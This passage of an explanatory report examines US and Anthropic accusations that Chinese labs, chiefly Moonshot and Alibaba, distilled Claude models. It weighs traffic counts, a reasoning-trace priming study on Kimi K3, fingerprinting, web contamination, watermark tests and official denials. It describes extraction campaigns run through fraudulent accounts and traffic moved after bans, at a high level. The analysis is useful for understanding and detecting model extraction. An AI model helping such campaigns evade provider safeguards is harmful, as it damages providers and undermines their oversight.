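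Fable's answers could therefore have influenced the last stage of K3's training, but not most of its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot made K3 out of Fable, but not to the claim that Moonshot used Fable to improve K3.

K3 could also have learned from other Claude models. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable in about the same period because its safeguards had spoiled their results, and Moonshot may have had the same problem. If so, Kratsios could be right that Moonshot copied Claude but wrong about which model it relied on.

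### Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba

In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. In September, it attributed over 151 million between May and July, more than five times as many.

A longer period explains only part of the increase. At the June letter's average of 640,000 a day, exchanges over the 92 days from May to July would have totaled 59 million, less than half the September total.

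Alibaba may also have used Claude more heavily over the summer. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in those five weeks, 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is more than three times the earlier average and almost three-quarters of the campaign's peak, which Anthropic put at nearly 3 million a day. For heavier use alone to explain the increase, Alibaba would have had to keep up that rate for eight weeks while Anthropic was banning its accounts and newspapers were reporting the accusation. It seems more likely that Anthropic also found earlier traffic that it had missed in June, although Alibaba could have kept up the rate, because it quickly moved its traffic after a ban.

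A change in definition could have had the same effect. The June letter described a campaign to extract skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning. The September report also covers Alibaba's use of Claude to build internal systems for developing models. When an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program, the agent may send 50 requests, and each could count as an exchange even if nobody used the answers for training. Anthropic's published descriptions don't show whether it counted such work in June.

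May falls entirely within both periods, so Anthropic could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing its counts for that month as of June and as of September. If the two counts were similar, the traffic must have grown after May. If the later count were much larger, Anthropic must have found more accounts or broadened its definition. Without those counts, the totals for the two periods don't establish that Alibaba's copying increased fivefold.

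### Evidence from the suspected student

Once a company releases a model, anyone can prompt it, although rival providers can't observe how it was trained. If the model was trained on Claude's outputs, its answers may resemble Claude's.

The best-known sign of copying is a model that gives another model's name as its own. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because a model learns what an AI assistant calls itself from its training text, and the web contains many conversations with ChatGPT. A year earlier, when users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini Pro had sometimes identified itself as a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. Gemini could have learned that answer from ordinary training text, without any secret campaign by Google to copy Baidu's model.

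Statistical fingerprinting identifies a model by many small patterns in its writing. Researchers collect thousands of answers from several models, train a classifier to tell the models apart by word choice, sentence length and formatting, and then run it on answers from the model suspected of copying. Copyleaks, a company that sells detectors of AI-written text, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed about 74% of texts from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI. But it had trained them on only four families of models, none from DeepSeek. Such classifiers can show which of the four R1 resembles most, but they can't show what caused the resemblance.

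*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) examined whether Kimi K3 reasons like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers took the first 1% of Claude's reasoning on a question (four to ten tokens in the examples below) and placed it at the start of K3's reasoning. K3 then continued the reasoning and wrote an answer. As a control, K3 also answered the question without Claude's opening.

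The researchers compared the first 100 tokens of each answer with Claude's answer and calculated how many single tokens, pairs and triples the two had in common. A higher score means more shared wording. The table shows the closest match in each condition.

| Question | Tokens from Claude | K3 with Claude's opening | K3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between points on a line | 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
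| Identifying a hydrocarbon | 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| A differential equation | 7 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| A professor's umbrellas | 10 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| The dimension of a curve | 4 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

In all five examples, the opening made K3's answer more like Claude's, sometimes strikingly. In the curve example, the opening was just "We have a curve". K3 used headings, as Claude had, when given this opening, but wrote a compact answer with no headings when it wasn't. One explanation is that K3 had trained on text by Claude and a few familiar words were enough to bring back the style.

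The likeness was mostly in the wording. K3's reasoning came closer to Claude's in length in only two of the five cases. In the umbrella problem, Claude's reasoning began with a guess that the professor gets wet on a fraction q/(n + q) of trips, where n is the number of umbrellas, p is the chance of rain and q is 1 − p. K3 received the words just before this guess but continued with the correct answer, p(1 − p)/(n + 1 − p), which includes the factor p that Claude's guess had left out, so K3 was evidently not reciting Claude's solution from memory.

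The researchers call this part of their work exploratory, and five examples can't show how often the effect occurs. Language models also tend to continue in the style they are given, so an opening in full sentences might change the style of many models that never trained on Claude. The effect would be much better evidence if Claude's openings changed K3's style more than other models' openings did, and more than they changed the style of models from developers nobody suspects. Even then, it would support a connection with Opus 4.8, but Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5.

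### How a model can resemble Claude without a campaign

People paste answers from Claude and ChatGPT into websites, forums and code, so any developer who collects web pages for training will collect some of them. When DeepSeek published its work on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not included such text deliberately. Accidental collection could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could also be a convenient excuse.

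Public datasets, such as the WildChat conversations and the s1 project's Gemini traces, are a more concentrated source. The August study found 6,708 recorded sessions of Claude, GPT and Gemini agents on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A Chinese laboratory could download all of these without opening an account with an American company. It could also buy conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

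A model can also come to resemble another indirectly. If one developer trains a model on Claude's answers and releases it, a second developer's model can pick up some of Claude's habits by training on the first model's answers. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese open models.

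A provider could run a better test by marking its answers to a suspected cluster of accounts with a watermark used nowhere else. If a rival's model later showed traces of that watermark, the provider would know that answers from those accounts had reached the model's training data. Web pages and ordinary datasets would not explain the similarity unless the account operators had sold or published the answers. The test would not identify who ordered the collection, but it would link specific accounts to a specific model, which neither the provider's logs nor the rival model's style can do alone.

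### Replies from the accused and from China

The accused companies have mostly kept silent. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters or CyberScoop in July, and Alibaba told The Next Web it had no comment. Xian's post is the most specific reply, but it is an employee's joke on social media, not an official denial. The silence is poor evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing.

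The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them groundless and a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. After the accusation against Moonshot, China again insisted that its progress was independent, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). These statements reject the accusations as a whole but don't dispute any particular account, date or count.

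*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". The article also quotes Elon Musk, who accused Anthropic of stealing training data itself, and mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Anthropic's conduct towards authors is a fair reason to accuse it of hypocrisy, but it is not evidence about whether Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

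Shen reports that AI experts outside the companies also objected to the July accusation. They called it "political" and "reckless", complained that officials had given no justification, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. The copyright argument is about whether copying Claude would be theft, not whether Moonshot did it. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger, and the September advisory didn't resolve it. The agencies repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data, but gave no amount or source.

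Diplomacy has made the argument harder to settle. In April, the State Department instructed embassies to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as the United States extending its domestic policy agenda abroad. Xiao Qian of the Centre for International Security and Strategy, quoted by ASIS International, said that the belief that such theft occurs shapes American policy whether or not anyone has fully substantiated it.

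### How much distillation contributed

Even if every campaign took place as the agencies describe it, we would not know how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. R1 provides some evidence that it was not essential. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any example traces. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The base model may have absorbed some of ChatGPT's answers from the web, but most of this improvement came from practice and automatic scoring. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work on reasoning.

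That result doesn't settle the question for later models. V3.2 and K3 are agents that write software and use tools over many steps, and good examples of such work are harder to obtain and to score automatically than examples from competition mathematics. The volume of traffic Anthropic reports suggests the laboratories found Claude's answers useful. Anthropic's comparison of student models trained on full reasoning traces and on summaries shows that the teacher's text can matter.

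US officials have expressed doubts about what copiers gain. In the April memo, Kratsios warned of products that appear to match American models "on select benchmarks", which implies that the match may be superficial. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese laboratories should fall behind once the new defences work. Outsiders can watch for this, although tighter chip controls or a shortage of researchers could also cause it.

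Measuring the effect of answers from American models directly would require training the same base model with and without them and comparing the results. Moonshot could do this for K3, but it would have to admit that it had the answers.
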